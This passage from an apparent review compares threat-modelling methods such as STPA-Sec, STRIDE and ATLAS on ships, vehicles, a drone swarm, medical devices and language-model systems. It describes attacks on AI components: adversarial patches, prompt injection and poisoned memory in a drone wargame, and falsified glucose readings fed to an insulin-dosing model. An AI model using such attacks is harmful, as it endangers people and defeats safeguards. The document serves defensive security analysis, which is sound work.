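To measure precision, someone has to judge whether each scenario is feasible. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for an experiment on this judgement, reports that none of the earlier studies it reviewed had investigated how to support it. Precision can also depend on how well the team documents its threats. At one company in Tuma's study, 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 threats were marked wrong, but 13 of those 15 gave too little information to judge. A separate "cannot tell" category would have distinguished poor documentation from poor analysis.

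Assessors also need each team's list of rejected scenarios. At the same company, the STRIDE team reported six correct threats that the eSTRIDE team did not. The eSTRIDE team had discussed three of these and decided that the attack was not feasible, so counting unique findings alone would be misleading.

Recall depends on who wrote the reference list of threats. Scandariato and colleagues accepted a threat as correct only if it clearly related to an entry in a published catalogue of STRIDE threats. That was reasonable in a study of STRIDE alone, since the students used the same catalogue. In a comparison with STPA-Sec, the finding that the approver sees only the agent's summary could count as an error, because no catalogue entry describes this shop's screen.

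A catalogue method would have an even greater advantage if the reference list were the catalogue itself. An analyst going through ATLAS row by row could miss an entry only by wrongly ruling it out. Missing the system-level scenarios that ATLAS lacks would not lower the analyst's recall, because those scenarios would not be on the reference list.

A list drawn from incidents and testing is fairer because it does not come from any of the methods. The shop could search its past refunds for double payments and hire testers to attack the agent. Each source has gaps. For example, testers can easily plant instructions in delivery notes but are unlikely to discover that an approver is helping a friend. It is best to use both sources and to finish the list before the teams hand in their results.

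Some comparisons have no outside list of scenarios, so they must measure recall against the two methods' combined findings. In the invented example, A's recall is then 40/58, or 0.69. If 80 scenarios exist, A's true recall is only 40/80, or 0.50.

A method can produce a long list of risks and still have poor accuracy. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared three safety methods, including STPA but not STPA-Sec. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

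### Faults in published comparisons

Most of the common faults are visible in a paper's description of who did the work and how.

| Fault | How it shows in the paper | What it does to the result |
|---|---|---|
| One team uses the methods in sequence | The same people carry out every analysis | The later method gains from ideas that the earlier one prompted, or seems to add little because the team records only what is new |
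| Different scopes | One model includes operators, developers or training data and the other does not | The method gets credit for the wider scope |
| Authors test their own method | The paper introduces one of the methods, and its authors mark the results | Training, effort and close decisions may all favour the new method |
| No feasibility check | The paper gives totals but no number of rejected scenarios | The team that lists most freely wins |
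| One analyst or team per method | Each method has a single total, with no range | Skill and method are impossible to separate |
| No matching rule | The paper gives an overlap but not who matched the entries or how | Readers cannot check which findings are unique |

Even a careful study can have some of these faults. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme scored four safety methods against a benchmark analysis, counting false alarms as well as hits. STPA did best overall, but a single analyst applied each method, so its result may be due to the analyst rather than the method.

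Tuma and colleagues used separate teams and realistic systems, but they had also devised eSTRIDE. The first author marked the threats and asked experts at each company about its five to ten doubtful cases. The researchers also assigned the priorities that eSTRIDE's main advantage depended on, although they checked the less clear-cut ones with the companies.

Labunets reduces this risk by dividing the work. Each method's inventors teach it to the participants, so nobody has to learn it from a competitor. The inventors also judge whether the participants applied it correctly, while industry experts rate the findings as unclear, generic, specific or valuable.

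Even a well-run trial needs repeating. In one of Labunets's experiments, participants found about 50% more threats with CORAS, which uses diagrams, than with a text-based method. In the next, a different text-based method produced about 40% more good threats than CORAS, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The direction of the difference also changed when Mbaka and Tuma replicated *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018). In the original, teams that went through the diagram element by element found slightly more correct threats per hour than teams that went interaction by interaction, and in the replication they found slightly fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, defined as a difference of no more than half a correct threat per hour, and could not show that they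 were.

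## STPA-Sec beside STRIDE and attack trees on ships and boats

Most of the published studies that come closest to comparing STPA-Sec directly with other methods are from shipping. Two deal with a model boat, one with a ship's ballast system and one with a conceptual autonomous ship. The analysts examined controllers, pumps, radio links and the people who operate them, and none of the studies centres on a learned component.

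Some of the results may still apply to a machine-learning system. A control structure shows commands and feedback whatever technology is inside the controller, so analysts who work from one and overlook a data link on a boat could easily overlook a similar link on the refund agent. The threat counts are less likely to apply, because they depend on the boat and on how finely the analysts divided their entries. These studies also cannot show whether a method helps analysts find poisoned training data, because the systems had none.

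### Three methods on the Revolt

*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) compares three methods on Revolt, a three-metre model of a concept ship for the Norwegian company DNV GL. An operator controlled the boat remotely at the time, and it lacked the sensors to track other objects, although the paper calls it autonomous.

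The study used STPA and STPA-Sec together as one analysis of safety and security. The second method was FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis), in which the analyst lists how each component could fail and how someone could misuse it. FMVEA sorts misuse into the six STRIDE threats, so its results are the closest this study has to a STRIDE result. The third method was CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems). The analyst starts from a use case, a description of something people do with the system, and uses guidewords to turn it into misuse cases. Sequence diagrams then show the order of the harmful steps.

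| Method | What the team analysed | Threats it mostly led to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | The embedded computer | Threats to a single component | Someone jams the wireless connection |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | Four control actions: position, speed, course and access to the boat's systems | Interactions between components or people | A speed command from shore comes too late because someone has jammed the Wi-Fi |
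| CHASSIS | One use case: operating and monitoring the boat remotely | Operating sequences | The operator starts before completing the safety and security procedures, while feedback is slow and commands take effect too late |

Jamming appears in two rows. The FMVEA entry covers only its effect on the connection, while the STPA-Sec entry also covers the late command that follows. A designer could address the FMVEA entry with a more robust radio. The STPA-Sec entry also prompts the designer to consider what the boat should do when no new speed command arrives.

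Another STPA entry involves no attacker. Someone sets the boat's route and launch position while the dock is withholding permission because other ships are leaving. The boat and the dock can both be working properly, so an analyst checking components one by one has little reason to consider this case.

Torkildson and colleagues credit this discovery to how they ran STPA. They listed the variables that matter to each command, such as whether the dock has given permission, and went through every combination of their values. This takes time when there are many variables, since even three variables with four values each give 64 combinations for one command. The procedure also considers one command at a time, although in an emergency the boat may have to turn and slow down at the same time. To cover such cases, the team added "speed up" and "slow down" as values of a variable in the table for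 changing course.

The reliance on variables also helps to explain why STPA-Sec can miss data theft. The tables may have no variable for whether the boat encrypts its stored data properly, so an analyst can complete them without considering it. The team did find some threats that could lead to a loss of information.

Some of the difference between the methods may be due to their scopes. Torkildson and colleagues limited FMVEA to the embedded computer because the other components connect to it in some way. An FMVEA of the whole boat would have produced a longer list, but each entry would still have started from one component. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the methods find different kinds of threat than that they find different numbers of threats. The team concludes that the other two methods can help analysts identify more hazards than FMVEA, but it gives examples rather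 than totals and concedes that the methods' different inputs make direct comparison difficult. It also ran FMVEA first, so the later analyses may have benefited from it.

They expect FMVEA and STPA to give more repeatable results than CHASSIS, which depends more on expert judgement, but they did not repeat any of the analyses to check. Hulme and colleagues measured weak to moderate reliability for STPA, which is a reason for caution.

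Torkildson and colleagues thought none of the three methods would be sufficient for a boat that learns. They expected both STPA with STPA-Sec and CHASSIS to do better than FMVEA, because the boat's operation can be described the same way however its controller works. They also wanted continuous verification while the boat learns. This is a judgement about future boats, and it could not be tested on Revolt.

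### What other models added to STPA-Sec

In 2019, Torkildson and colleagues studied Revolt again to find which other technique would best complement STPA-Sec. They tried five, including a business-process model, which shows the steps of an operation in order, and a socio-technical model, which shows each actor's goals and the information actors exchange.

| Technique added | New threats | What they concerned |
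|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 | Mostly missing encryption between components |
| Misuse cases | 2 | Data flow and encryption of communications |
| Attack tree | 1 | Tampering with the Wi-Fi network |
| Business-process model | 1 | A malicious operator installs a keylogger and steals information about the boat's manoeuvres and cargo |
| Socio-technical model | 0 | None |

These counts include only threats added to an existing list, so they do not show how many threats each technique would have found on its own. An attack tree could have found half of the threats on the STPA-Sec list and still have been credited with only one addition.

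The counts are small, but one missed threat is enough to show that the STPA-Sec list was incomplete. The misses are also consistent with the same gap, since neither an unencrypted link nor a keylogger changes a command.

The counts are much weaker evidence for ranking the five techniques. The data-flow diagram covered the whole control structure, while the business-process model covered only the operation of the embedded computer. If four of the five data-flow threats were the same fault on different links, merging them would leave two, the same as for misuse cases. The two misuse-case threats also concerned data flow and encryption, so they may repeat some of the five, which would leave only seven different threats among the table's nine entries.

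The analysts had already written in 2018 that STPA-Sec could miss improper encryption, so they had a good idea of what to look for when they drew the data flows. They had also had more time to think about the boat. To separate the effect of the diagram from the effect of a second look, another team would have to spend the same time going through the STPA-Sec analysis again.

A small remotely controlled boat has few people around it whose goals could conflict, so the zero also doesn't show that socio-technical models are useless. The refund agent has customers, an approver and perhaps the approver's friends, and their goals could conflict.

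Torkildson and colleagues made the first data-flow diagram by converting the control structure piece by piece, with a data link for each command or feedback path. This is quick, but the diagram omits whatever the control structure left out. Later in the study they did the security analysis before looking for unsafe control actions, and added flows that did not directly serve control, such as a 4G connection. With the new diagram they found more links that needed encryption, including those between the embedded computer and the microcontrollers, and between the video cameras and the controllers.

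They conclude that starting with security reveals more safety risks. But they compared their results with their own 2018 analysis, and as evidence they list four groups of links that need protection rather than a count of new unsafe control actions. The list would also be too short for a boat with a learned vision system, because encryption protects a camera's pictures on their way to the controller but not against someone who puts a misleading object in front of the camera.

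### The same idea on a car key

Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, object to the piece-by-piece conversion because it does not start by looking at the system from the perspective of its data. Their version of STPA-Sec still starts from losses but replaces the control structure with a diagram of functions, such as transmitting or encrypting data. The analyst asks what happens if a function does not run, runs under bad conditions or takes too long. Possible causes include the function itself, its inputs, the computing resources and the links.

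The data-flow version of STPA-Sec was compared with ordinary STPA-Sec on a conventional system, a smartphone that locks and unlocks a car over Bluetooth. The data-flow analysis produced a counterpart to every scenario from ordinary STPA-Sec, and it also found others. In one of these, an attacker occupies the computing resources so that a function finishes too late.

Yu and colleagues matched scenarios in a way that favoured the data-flow version. In one STPA-Sec scenario, an attacker changes the phone's screen so that the user sends the wrong command, and in another, the user sends it because the system shows the car's state incorrectly. They matched both to a single data-flow scenario in which someone fools a legitimate user into using incorrect data. That scenario covers both cases, but a designer would learn less from it about what to repair. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this when they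 say that their version shows which function a problem occurs in, while STPA-Sec shows which use of the system it occurs in.

The study also shows that STPA-Sec can cover leaks. Yu and colleagues had listed leaks of sensitive information among the system's vulnerabilities, and their STPA-Sec table includes the door controller registering with the server in a way that risks exposing data. The command works, but they counted it as insecure because of how the system carries it out. An analyst could treat the refund agent's requests the same way. That would still leave out stored data, such as the log, because no command has to involve it.

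The same people carried out both analyses and had designed one of the methods. They think that doing both analyses themselves makes the results comparable but may also make them less valid, and they planned experiments with different groups of analysts.

### The ballast pump

Sahay and colleagues compared STPA-Sec directly with STRIDE and a third method, CORAS. They applied STPA-Sec to one command on their model ship, "start pump", which the engine controller sends to the ballast pump. They listed 17 unsafe control actions: eight for giving the command, four for not giving it, three for bad timing and two for running the pump too long or too briefly.

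Only about five of the 17 are unsafe control actions as the *STPA Handbook* defines them, including starting the pump when nobody needs it and giving it the wrong water level. The rest are causes, and some are repeated. "The engine controller is compromised because of an external hacker" appears in substance twice, once as a reason for giving the command and once as a reason for not giving it. Component failure and human interference also appear twice each. An analyst who followed the handbook would move the causes to the loss scenarios, which would lower the total without losing any content.

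The STRIDE analysis lists one threat of each type for the bridge controller, the engine controller and the ballast tank with its pump. Six types and three components always give 18 threats if the analyst fills every cell, so the two totals, 17 and 18, don't show which method is more productive.

The ratings are more informative:

| Component | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
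| Bridge controller | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Repudiation | Information disclosure |
| Engine controller | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service | Elevation of privilege | Repudiation, information disclosure |
| Ballast tank and pump | None | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Repudiation, information disclosure |

The pump has no high-risk threats because it has no internet connection and an attacker would have to get through several other systems first. Information disclosure is rated low-risk throughout because a leak would not disturb the ship's operation. The shop could not use the same rating, because its owners count a leak of customer data as a loss.

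Sahay and colleagues did not match the two lists, but at least one path appears in both. They illustrate the main advantage of STPA-Sec with wrong figures from the bridge controller, and these figures also appear in their STRIDE analysis. There, an attacker tampers with the navigation data on its way to the engine controller, and the water in the ballast tank rises or falls as a result. So they followed an interaction between components under STRIDE too. In this case, STPA-Sec added the possibility that the figures are wrong without an attack.

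The remedies also overlap. The STPA-Sec analysis led to a limit that keeps the water from reaching a dangerous level, whoever or whatever caused the command. The STRIDE analysis led to encryption of the data and checks on the inputs to the engine controller and the ballast tank. A good input check at the tank could provide much of the same protection as the limit, but it would not stop a pump that runs too long after a valid command.

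They mainly criticise STPA-Sec for leaving open how someone compromises the engine controller. They say a team needs threat modelling of the individual components to find that out. Part of this gap comes from their own analysis, because they put causes into the table of unsafe control actions and went on to constraints without working the causes out as full loss scenarios.

But STPA also gives analysts little help with those scenarios. In *Review of cybersecurity risk analysis methods and tools*, Alanen, Linnosmaa and colleagues (2022) assessed methods for nuclear power plants and found this last step of STPA vague, though the earlier steps were well defined.

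STRIDE only partly closed the gap. Sahay and colleagues note in their table that an attacker spoofing the engine controller would have to be on board or get through several systems, and they admit that it is not easy to see how the spoofing could happen. They do describe one concrete route to the ballast computer, in which a service engineer plugs in an infected USB stick.

The CORAS diagrams gave more detail about weaknesses. In one diagram, malware infects the ship's electronic charts because the chart system has no antivirus protection and doesn't restrict which programs can run. The charts then send a wrong route to the bridge controller. But CORAS has no structured way to find such threats and depends on what the participating experts can think of.

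In their view, STRIDE leaves out safety and the physical side of the ship. A pump that breaks down for lack of maintenance doesn't fit naturally into STRIDE's six threat types, because there is no attacker. Both the STPA-Sec table and the CORAS diagrams include this kind of failure.

The test provides less evidence about confidentiality. Sahay and colleagues criticise the causal factors in STPA-Sec for concentrating on integrity and availability. Two of their five hazards concern uncontrolled transmission of data, but the only command they analysed starts a pump and is unlikely to lead to either hazard. Analysing the cargo management system, which exchanges shipment details with computers ashore, would have tested that weakness better.

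### Two teams on a conceptual ship

In the study by Carreras Guzman and colleagues, one of the two independent teams used a related method, STPA-Extension, instead of STPA-Sec. Alanen and colleagues describe it as adding two security categories to the usual four types of unsafe control action and including deliberate causes in the loss scenarios. Analysts therefore consider security one step earlier than in the STPA-Sec procedure used on the refund agent.

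The other team used UFoI-E, which stands for Uncontrolled Flows of Information and Energy. *Combined Safety and Security Risk Analysis using the UFoI-E method* presents it as a way to cover the close interactions between the layers of a system and its surroundings. The layers are the computers, the physical equipment and the devices that connect them. The method includes checklists of digital and physical threats, and of barriers that could prevent, detect or respond to them. Like an attack catalogue, these checklists give an analyst much more ready-made material than STPA does.

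The teams compared the methods on effort and on what they called relative completeness. DTU RiskLab's *Comparison of risk assessment methods for Cyber-Physical systems* (2021) reports that, for a similar effort, the relative completeness of each method varied in scope. This means neither method was more complete in every area, and the researchers proposed combining them.

A relative measure suits a ship that exists only as a concept, because there are no incident records to check either list against, but it cannot show how much both teams missed. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome because DTU RiskLab had developed UFoI-E, though the mixed result makes it less likely that this interest determined the findings.

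Alanen and colleagues warn that it is hard to judge whether the control structure in STPA-Extension is complete, and that analysts have to consider separately any threats they cannot identify from that structure.

### Self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars are closer to machine-learning systems than these boats are, because their software normally has learned parts. In *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, Lee and Madnick (2021) compared CHASSIS with cybersafety, a method based on STPA and STPA-Sec, for a fleet of self-driving ride-sharing vehicles. But they concentrated on over-the-air software updates, not on how the software drives.

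Their control structure included the company's management, its control centre and the suppliers of the updates. From it they identified 15 unsafe control actions. In one, management starts the service without an agreement with the network provider. In others, the supplier sends an update too late or the control centre installs unauthorised software. They report finding more hazards with cybersafety than with CHASSIS and deriving more effective requirements from it, particularly where organisations and people interact with the technology. They recommend CHASSIS as a supplement for tracking information through its life cycle.

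*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) describes an earlier comparison of STPA-Sec and CHASSIS on autonomous vehicles in similar terms. According to the paper, STPA-Sec's strengths were in the socio-technical aspects, while CHASSIS addressed information flows and what attackers might do.

Lee and Madnick also checked both sets of results against a past attack on a vehicle, which the ship studies did not do. They judged that the cybersafety recommendations would probably have reduced the risk. This outside check is useful but fairly lenient, because Madnick's group had developed cybersafety and the pair already knew about remote attacks on cars. Their introduction describes how two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee.

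A learned component could change the analysis in one cell of their table. They marked the supplier sending a periodic update as "not hazardous", and listed hazards only for a missing or late update. A genuine update can be hazardous if it contains a new driving model that recognises pedestrians less reliably, or one trained on data that an attacker has poisoned. The entry on unauthorised software would not cover such an update either, because the supplier would be authorised to send it. Any faulty program could cause a similar problem, though the fault would be harder to find in a learned model.

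Other studies analyse learned driving components or self-driving vehicles but do not compare STPA-Sec with another method. *SecMLOps* (2026) applies STRIDE to a pedestrian-detection system in sessions with a security engineer, a system architect and a data scientist. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) compares STRIDE with ATT&CK and the DREAD scoring scheme on autonomous-vehicle designs. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) links STRIDE to CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, and tries the combination on examples from a car-security standard.

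*UniSTPA* (2025) is an STPA safety analysis of end-to-end driving, in which a learned system handles the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions. It criticises earlier STPA work for concentrating on separate modules of conventional self-driving systems. It also mentions a method by Liu and colleagues that adds STRIDE to STPA-SafeSec, another security version of STPA, to calculate risks for connected automated vehicles. Because this method combines the two, it cannot show what either would have found alone.

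## STPA-Sec on AI-enabled systems

No published study appears to compare STPA-Sec with STRIDE, attack trees or ATLAS by applying the methods separately to the same machine-learning or agent system. The closest match in method is the test by Sahay and colleagues on a ship's ballast pump, which had no learned component.

Researchers who study learned systems have often combined methods instead. Qi and colleagues found papers that combined STPA with UFoI-E, with bow-tie diagrams and with fault trees, which break an accident down into its causes. The thesis *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems* builds its attack trees inside the STPA-Sec analysis, so it cannot be used to compare the two as separate methods. It covers the area of an open-pit mine where a shovel operator loads a driverless truck, and examines the operator's command for the truck to stop.

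Parada's thesis applies STPA-Sec to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) had earlier argued that AI raises its own security management problems because it has components that traditional systems lack. The field is broad, so the thesis gives general recommendations for supervised learning. Many teams can use them, but each would still have to draw its own control structure to find a gap like the refund approver not seeing the customer's mail.

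### STRIDE against eight methods at once

The closest work to a direct comparison is *Beyond STRIDE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster from Korea University and Samsung SDS. The researchers derived design requirements for AI services with STRIDE alone, which produced 27, and then with eight methods together, including STPA, which produced 103. They checked both sets against 100 technical obligations in the EU's AI Act. The STRIDE requirements covered 24% of the obligations, and none of those on transparency or human oversight. The larger set covered 98%.

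These figures provide little evidence about STPA-Sec. Lee and colleagues used the safety method rather than STPA-Sec, and they don't report how many of the 103 requirements came from it. Eight methods would normally produce more requirements than one, if only because the analysts spend longer on them. Measuring against the Act also favours the larger set, since the Act covers matters such as transparency that STRIDE was never meant to address. STRIDE's score of 24% shows that it is narrower than the Act, but not that it misses attacks.

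Using STPA, Lee and colleagues found hazards in which an AI agent causes harm through actions it is fully authorised to take. They say that threat-centred methods such as STRIDE do not detect these hazards. The refund agent's second payment to a forgetful customer is an example of such harm. A STRIDE analyst who traces attacks, as Nagaraja and colleagues did, would detect some of these hazards.

### A wargame with a drone swarm

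The most informative trial of STPA-Sec on an AI system comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise in which one team defended a swarm of drones watching the perimeter of a military base, and another team planned attacks on the swarm.

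A single operator supervises the swarm. The operator states an intent to an AI agent, which sends mission commands through a tool server. A flight control system turns these commands into movements. A computer vision model reports what it detects in the sensor data. The agent passes alerts and the state of the system back to the operator.

The defenders followed the usual STPA-Sec steps and gave priority to mitigations that would work against several attacks. The attackers used a modified version because they had incomplete knowledge of the system. They chose which losses and hazards to bring about, then worked out what any such drone would have to do to avoid them, using a design method that Walsh and colleagues credit to Poh. This gave them five responsibilities:

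- planning the mission
- avoiding obstacles and other aircraft
- turning the plan into actions
- keeping the drone stable on its route
- recognising and remembering what it should report

They derived unsafe control actions and attacks from these, preferring attacks that would work regardless of how the defenders had built the system. They also listed what they would need to find out before attacking.

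All five responsibilities exist in the defenders' system. This is encouraging for attackers who can see a system only from outside, but almost any surveillance drone must have these responsibilities. A stricter test would also count the parts of the real design that the attackers missed.

Both teams named the same four losses: injury or death, damage to equipment, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information. The hazards they identified also mostly matched.

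| Defenders' hazards | Attackers' hazards |
|---|---|
| Drone too close to another object in flight | Drone too close to another aircraft |
| Drone too close to terrain | Drone too close to the ground or an object |
| False detection of hostile activity; failure to detect it | Drone unable to collect and report mission data accurately |
| Data sent over an insecure channel; data released to someone unauthorised | Drone unable to protect mission data |
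| Adversary captures a drone | Attacker gains physical access to a drone |
| None | Drone becomes uncontrollable |

Walsh and colleagues expected this agreement, because hazards don't depend on how engineers build a system, so the gap in the last row is more surprising. The defenders had the full design but missed a hazard that the attackers found without it, which is that a drone could end up beyond anyone's control. Some of the resulting crashes would fall under the hazards about distance, but nothing on the defenders' list would prompt them to ask which commands could cause this loss of control.

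### Three ways past the alert

Walsh and colleagues work through three attacks that lead to the same unsafe control action, in which a drone gives no alert when an unidentified person is present.

In one attack, the intruders dress like the base's own troops, because the system must not raise alerts about them. The attack fails because the defenders had chosen to identify friendly troops with AprilTags, visual markers that a camera can read. In the field, the result would depend on whether an intruder could copy a marker. An analyst using STRIDE would consider this question under spoofing.

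Another attack uses adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to make a vision model miss whatever they are placed on. The defenders had considered training the model to resist these patterns and preprocessing its input images. The exercise could not establish whether either measure would be enough, and its recorded outcome is that practical testing is required.

The remaining attack is a decoy. A drone leaves its planned route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers create something ambiguous away from the real threat. The defenders have no mitigation for this, and the attack succeeds.

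The decoy is a system-level scenario: the vision model's uncertainty is justified, the drone follows its rule, and nobody has broken into anything. A team can settle such a case from the design, because the outcome follows from the rule. The success of the patches, however, depends on the particular model's error rate, which no control structure contains. A paper exercise is therefore likely to give firmer answers about how a system is organised than about its learned parts.

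### Twenty-one attacks

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, although Walsh and colleagues list only 20 by name. All but one were relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated 10 and missed 11. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks and prepare for them. The totals only partly support this, because they don't show how many of the anticipated attacks succeeded. The defenders may have missed all ten attacks that at least partly succeeded, in which case anticipating an attack was always enough to stop it. But the totals would be the same if the defenders had anticipated most of those ten, and then anticipation would have helped very little.

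The defenders found about half of the attacks on the attackers' list, which is a useful warning to any team that regards its own STPA-Sec analysis as complete. The result is weaker evidence of how many attacks exist, because both teams worked from losses, hazards and unsafe control actions and could both have missed attacks that this approach tends to hide.

Data theft may be an example. The attackers put the loss of sensitive information first on their list of losses, and one of their hazards was a drone that cannot protect its mission data. Yet none of the 20 named attacks is plainly an attempt to eavesdrop or copy data. Some, such as prompt injection or leaving a drone unable to navigate, could indirectly lead to a leak, and the unnamed attack might be a theft. Still, the lack of a clear data-theft attack among those named is consistent with the gap that Torkildson and colleagues and Yu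 and colleagues found on conventional systems.

Other gaps limit what anyone can infer from the numbers. Walsh and colleagues don't say how many attacks the defenders anticipated that the attackers did not propose, so no one can estimate how many both teams missed. The study had only one team on each side, and the paper doesn't report how many people were on each team, how long the work took or who judged the outcomes.

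### Did the method widen the attackers' view?

Walsh and colleagues also conclude that STPA-Sec steers attackers towards the whole system, including how its components depend on one another, instead of the generative model alone. The names of the attacks make it possible to check part of this. Sorted roughly by what they work on, the 20 fall into four groups:

| What the attack works on | Attacks | Examples | Prompts in other methods |
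|---|---|---|---|
| Learned models | 5 | Adversarial patches, prompt injection, poisoned memory | ATLAS lists prompt injection and context poisoning |
| Sensors, navigation, communications and computing | 7 | Radio jamming, interference with satellite positioning, network flooding | STRIDE has tampering and denial of service for data flows |
| Operating rules and limits, or the operator's attention | 5 | Disguise, decoys, too many alerts at once | Spoofing fits the disguise, but nothing fits the decoy as directly |
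| Physical surroundings | 3 | Obstacles that are hard to detect, bad weather | Few in either method |

Fifteen of the 20 attacks target something other than a learned model, but a team using STRIDE and ATLAS might also have found many of the 12 attacks on models, sensors and links. The decoy and the flood of alerts are stronger evidence for STPA-Sec, because the usual STRIDE chart doesn't prompt a team to consider denial of service against a person. No team in the exercise used STRIDE or ATLAS, though, so it is unknown whether a STRIDE team would have missed these attacks.

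Walsh and colleagues use other SEI research to draw a contrast with the way AI red teams usually work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cybersecurity red teams. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component.

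This is good evidence that the two groups have worked separately, but it is a poor baseline for the drone exercise. The papers covered other systems and tasks, and attackers can exploit a drone's radio links, battery and exposure to weather to attack something besides the model. Sinha and colleagues also propose a different remedy for the narrow focus, which is to have AI specialists work with cybersecurity red teams and use the red teams' established procedures. Such a mixed team might consider just as wide a range of attacks without STPA-Sec.

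The defenders' response to the adversarial patches counts slightly against the conclusion. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied attacks of this kind on image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on preventing them, and that designers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add proper controls. A structural analysis ought to be most useful in this situation, but both of the defenders' recorded ideas deal with the vision model or its input images. Neither changes the system around the model, for example by adding a different kind of sensor or having the operator check areas where the drones have reported nothing.

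The exercise therefore tests how complete a defence is when a second team attacks it, but does not measure whether STPA-Sec is better than another method. That comparison would require other attacking teams to use STRIDE or ATLAS, starting from the same limited description of the swarm.

### Medical devices fed false data

The most detailed STPA-Sec results on real products with learned components are for medical devices. *SAM*, by Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues, examines descriptions of 20 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and presents a general control structure for them. The structure has six elements: the patient, a sensor, an actuator such as an insulin pump, a medical practitioner, an interface device such as a phone, and the machine-learning model, which acts as the controller. An analyst adapts the structure to the product. A heart monitor, for instance,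 needs no actuator because a practitioner decides on the treatment.

This work concentrates on attackers who feed a model false data while the device is in use. A manufacturer may secure the model, but patients and hospitals connect it to sensors from several brands, each with its own weaknesses. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) report in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* that 11 of 15 devices they had examined by hand were open to such attacks.

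The main example is an app that recommends insulin doses. The hazard is dangerously low blood sugar, and the unsafe control action is giving too much insulin. An attacker falsifies the glucose readings on their way to the model, which calculates too large a dose, and the patient or a pump delivers it. An analyst using STRIDE would list the same attack as tampering with the data flow that carries the readings. STPA-Sec adds the path from the reading to the patient. It should also lead the analyst to look for a missing check, such as comparing the dose with the reading on the meter. The nine steps the language model generated for this attack don't include such a check.

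False readings can also occur without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports of adverse events involving devices with learned components between 2015 and 2024. About 61% of the reported problems concerned poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negatives. A check that catches an implausible reading could therefore help against both accidents and attacks.

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attacks by building loss scenarios from CVE, MITRE's public catalogue of known software flaws. Its tool takes the control structure as given, finds the technologies mentioned in the device's documents and looks each one up in CVE. A language model then selects the flaws that could let an attacker inject false data, and another prompt turns each of those into an attack in five fixed stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

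On five devices, the tool retrieved 165 flaws and selected 57, of which the researchers judged 36 relevant, a precision of 63%. To look for misses, they checked a random 22 of the 108 rejected flaws and found none relevant, which they describe as 100% recall in the sample. But if the tool had wrongly rejected 12 flaws, a sample this small would still have included none of them about 5% of the time. The tool also retrieved only the ten most recent entries for each technology, so it could have missed older flaws before selection.

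Hallajiyan and colleagues report that 95.3% of the generated attack scenarios were accurate. This figure is the average of the percentages for five devices. Four devices scored 100%, but one of those had only one scenario and another had only four. The fifth, a system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes, scored 76.5% and had 17 of the 36 scenarios. Counting every scenario equally gives 32 correct out of 36, or 89%. To judge accuracy, two other language models checked whether each step was consistent with the device and the flaw, but nobody tried the attacks on the devices.

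The tool's instructions also limit what it can find. They require the language model to reject any flaw that only discloses information or only blocks a service, so a flaw that exposes patients' records without altering them never becomes a scenario.

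## STRIDE and attack catalogues on language-model and agent systems

Four studies published between December 2025 and August 2026 examined how well STRIDE, related methods or attack catalogues cover the threats to language-model and agent systems. None included STPA-Sec, but they can still show where the alternatives fall short and whether a longer list of threats would help.

### Three methods on a report-writing system

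*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026) compares three threat-modelling methods on a working system at a small German firm. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes customised market reports. Its data-flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external parties. The researchers examined only four processes that use generative AI, along with the flows into and out of them.

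They searched the literature, narrowed 337 papers to eight and took three methods from those. The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework sorts a system's assets into groups, such as data and models, and lists STRIDE threats for each group. ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI, a software tool, adds assets such as prompts to the data-flow diagram and takes its threats from ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange.

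The researchers used all three methods themselves and compared the results with OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications. One of those risks, weaknesses in the databases that models search, did not apply to this system.

| OWASP category | What it covers | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that overrides the model's instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
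| Sensitive information disclosure | Private or technical data in the model's output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Manipulated data or a manipulated model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
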